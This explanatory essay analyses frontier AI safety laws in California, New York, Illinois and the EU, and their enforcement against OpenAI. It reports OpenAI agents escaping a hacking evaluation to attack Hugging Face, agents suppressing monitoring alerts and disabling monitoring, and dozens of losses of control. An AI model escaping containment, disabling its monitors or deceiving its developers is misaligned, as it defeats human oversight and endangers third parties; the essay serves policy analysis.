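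The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have caused any of these. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation of hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue over whether the company had to report the attack.

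The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These provisions close part of the gap in whistleblower protection that Bommasani and colleagues described.

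A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that notices a missing report can complain but cannot take the company to court under this section.

The $1 million maximum penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. In the earlier invented example, a developer gained $5 million by skipping a test. If the Attorney General proved that it had broken its framework, published an incomplete report and lied about its compliance, three maximum penalties would total $3 million, leaving it $2 million ahead. But SB 53 lacks the 30-day right to cure in Anthropic's proposal, so running the test late would not automatically cancel the penalty.

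Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. A California Legislature analysis lists changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internal use confidential. An earlier draft also required annual outside audits starting in 2030, which would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. With a $10 million penalty, the developer in the example would have had reason to run its test if it thought the chance of paying it was above 50%.

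According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had earlier denied that the company opposed the bill, saying that it only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards.

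### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York also softened its RAISE Act before finalizing it. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million, a tenth of the original limits of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It dropped audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

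New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The office can write regulations (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It could therefore make the statute's requirements more precise without waiting for the legislature.

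Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework and audit duties start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so Illinois is relying on auditors to be ready two years sooner than California's drafters had planned. The law firm Latham & Watkins sets out the penalties, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* covers the whistleblower protections, and a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft gives the deadline for reporting incidents.

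| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
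| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the fine for a first violation is no higher than in California.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, which enforces its rules on general-purpose models, much greater power over them. Articles 91 to 93 allow the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A fine that large could outweigh the gain from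 an early launch, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model without having to estimate that gain.

### Federal law has not displaced the state laws

The state laws were still in effect in early December 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute.

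The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws by other means. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these moves and notes that none is a statute.

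Pressure can still lead a state to change a law that has not been overridden. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could go further. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are central subjects of the three state statutes. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline that would instead let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones. The full text had not appeared by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes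 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that companies need a consistent national standard and that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. The small-business argument is weak for frontier rules, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

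Congress may also change course, since Democrats won both chambers in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) still expect states to move faster than Congress. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have preserved laws that apply to businesses generally, so if a federal statute displaced SB 53, California could probably still sue a developer for deceiving the public.

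### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "High" for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for models with that rating to have safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

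OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a High rating for hacking came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that neither its tests nor its internal experts had found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the model's system card.

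The two readings require very different evidence. On the Midas Project's reading, a High rating and missing safeguards are enough. OpenAI's own documents confirm the rating and give strong evidence that the safeguards were missing. On OpenAI's reading, an outsider must also show that the model could work alone for long periods. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on tests it believed were reasonable substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

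That answer casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but does not refute it, because a model can rank high on a benchmark without crossing the company's threshold. If the autonomy condition applies, though, OpenAI was judging its own compliance using a test it did not fully trust.

The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published its clarification alongside the model it applied to. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which helped draft SB 53, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have admitted departing from its plan or updated it before the release. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That requirement applied if OpenAI's statement changed the rule, but not if it only explained the existing one.

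Both groups had reasons to be suspicious of OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the company had subpoenaed them in 2025, asking about their funding and their communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Kwon said the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk. Anyone can compare the documents, so the complainants' hostility and OpenAI's motives matter little for interpreting the framework.

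SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements but no similar exception for failing to comply with a framework. OpenAI's sincerity might therefore protect it less against a charge of noncompliance, since a court could find that it broke its own rule by honestly misreading it.

No ruling, penalty or settlement over the release is publicly known. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office may have examined the complaint and found nothing wrong, or never looked at it. Publication let the Midas Project make a specific accusation within days. But only the Attorney General could take that accusation to court, and his office does not have to explain why it has not.

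### Fifteen states without a frontier AI law

General business law applies to developers even in states that have no statute like SB 53. In a letter dated 3 August 2026, 15 attorneys general from states that had not passed a comprehensive frontier AI law told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws through the attack on Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

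Their evidence came from public sources, including OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's technical report and the press. In the letter, they asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including those on earlier intrusions and on staff complaints about safeguards. They warned that a court could punish the company for failing to keep them, and demanded protection for any employee who reported wrongdoing. If the states sue, they could learn from these records what OpenAI knew before the attack, which they could not learn from any published evaluation.

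The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it can run them safely. OpenAI uses such evaluations to check whether a model has reached its Critical level. A developer that complied with the request for long might be unable to keep a promise to test for dangerous hacking ability. An order to run the tests securely would avoid that conflict, and California later asked a court for a similar order.

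Elections can change who decides whether to pursue such cases. Lau and colleagues report that in November Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, whose attorneys general had signed the letter. The new officials may continue the inquiry, widen it or drop it. A statute that only an attorney general can enforce also depends on whether that official chooses to act.

### What California says OpenAI told the public

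California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after serving the October subpoena described in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that the company's testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

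The deception claim rests on what OpenAI said about its safeguards. The California Attorney General alleges that the company misled its customers and the public in several ways:

- It said that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight.
- It said that it monitored its models robustly.
- It said that its secure test environments were strong enough to stop models from escaping and causing real damage.

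According to the complaint, OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

These assurances are claims about what OpenAI was already doing, which may make them easier to challenge than a promise about the future. A company that says it will test its next model and later changes its mind can argue that it meant what it said at the time. But a claim to watch every test constantly is false from the start if the company doesn't do it. To win, California still has to identify exactly what OpenAI said, when it said it, and how its practice differed, and a word like "robust" leaves more room for argument about that difference than "constant" does.

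The nuisance claim does not require a promise, so a company that had never said anything about safety could face it too. According to International Business Times UK, California argues that the risk unsafe testing poses to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the testing's benefits to society. The state is trying to enforce a general duty not to endanger the public, using the attack and similar incidents as evidence.

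The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, and a breach of another statute can count as one. SB 53 also expressly leaves other legal remedies in place, so California can use both laws.

General law lets the state seek remedies beyond the capped penalty in SB 53's main enforcement provision. In this suit, California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to take away profits gained through the alleged misconduct. The order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

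The fines depend on what the court counts as a violation. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two OpenAI defendants would together owe $400,000, which is less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted a misleading assurance once for each of a million users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Both counts are hypothetical, and the state would have to prove every violation.

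### Subpoenas and the limits of compulsion

Unlike a reader of system cards, an attorney general can demand records. But California alleges that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

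OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the company's work since the attack "extensive and transparent". When the October subpoena arrived, he had said OpenAI would provide information about the incident and its response.

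Without seeing the subpoenas and the replies, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI withheld documents it owed or resisted demands that were too broad. A lawsuit lets a judge settle such disputes and order the company to hand over evidence. California's claims about the testing and the subpoenas are still allegations, and no court has found that OpenAI broke the law.

Hugging Face supplied the first public evidence of the break-in, but much of the other evidence came from OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research published a month later, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office directly how many times it had lost control of its agents.

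A developer's disclosures can therefore help the state build a case against it, and SB 53 only partly prevents it from disclosing less. The law requires a summary of risk assessments for each released model, but not a public account of every time a model escapes during testing.

California can also hold OpenAI to the conditions of its restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires the new corporation's directors, in decisions about safety and security, to consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Because OpenAI wanted the states' permission, these conditions can be stricter than promises it would have made voluntarily, but outsiders will find it hard to check what directors consider.

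### Whether binding promises reward vague ones

If the law punishes companies for breaking their own rules, they have a reason to write rules that are hard to break. If Birch's framework promises a named biological weapons test before every release, Birch risks a penalty whenever it skips the test. Birch would be much safer promising to "conduct appropriate assessments", but that promise would be much less useful to everyone else. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how an unclear rule can help a company under scrutiny, even if OpenAI did not intend the ambiguity.

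Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires companies to adopt a voluntary plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it, and change it when necessary. He called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". On this view, the law mainly catches companies that make specific written commitments and then fail to keep track of them.

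A company's incentive to write vague rules grows with the penalty for breaking them. As an invented example, suppose a company expects to break one of its rules in 10% of its releases. Suppose also that an attorney general could prove 80% of those breaches if the rule were precise, but only 10% if it were vague.

| Penalty | Expected cost per release, precise rule | Expected cost per release, vague rule | Saving from vagueness |
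|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $80,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| $100 million | $8 million | $1 million | $7 million |

SB 53's cap on fines is low enough that a company would save little by writing a vague framework, so the fine alone would hardly affect how it writes one. Bad publicity or a court order might matter more. But if a legislature raised the penalty enough to deter serious breaches, companies would also save more by being vague, unless the law limited how vague a framework could be.

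SB 53 does this to some extent. The topics a framework must cover include thresholds, outside assessors and internal use. A company must also publish a justification when it materially changes the framework, so weakening a precise rule invites questions. However, the law requires companies to describe their *approach* to each topic, and a general description might be enough. They also have up to 30 days to publish a change. A company could perhaps revise a rule just before a release and reveal the revision weeks later, though the Attorney General could argue that only the published framework counted.

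The duty to report results is a better safeguard. Even if Birch promises only "appropriate assessments", its transparency report must summarise the assessments it made and what they found. If the report included no biological test, readers would see that Birch considered its assessments appropriate without one. The omission might not prove a violation, but customers, journalists and legislators could respond to it. If Birch reported a test it had not run, it would risk a charge of making a false statement.

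Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, although courts must interpret the act itself liberally to achieve its purposes. A legislature could add one, which would make ambiguous wording risky for companies, but they might respond by promising less.

Illinois and New York have other ways to deal with vague wording. An Illinois auditor has to decide what a framework requires before judging whether the company complied, so a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could arise during an annual review instead of after a launch. New York's new office might use its rulemaking power to require more specific documents. Both approaches depend on people willing to press a company for a definite answer, and the Illinois auditor will be working for the company it audits.

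A legislature could also set some requirements itself. For instance, it could require every developer to test before release whether a model can help with biological weapons, and to report the result in a standard format. A company could not weaken that duty by rewriting its framework. The required test could become obsolete, which is the usual objection to detailed technical rules. Letting a regulator update the list of tests would reduce this problem, but the regulator would need enough expertise to know when a test had stopped being useful.
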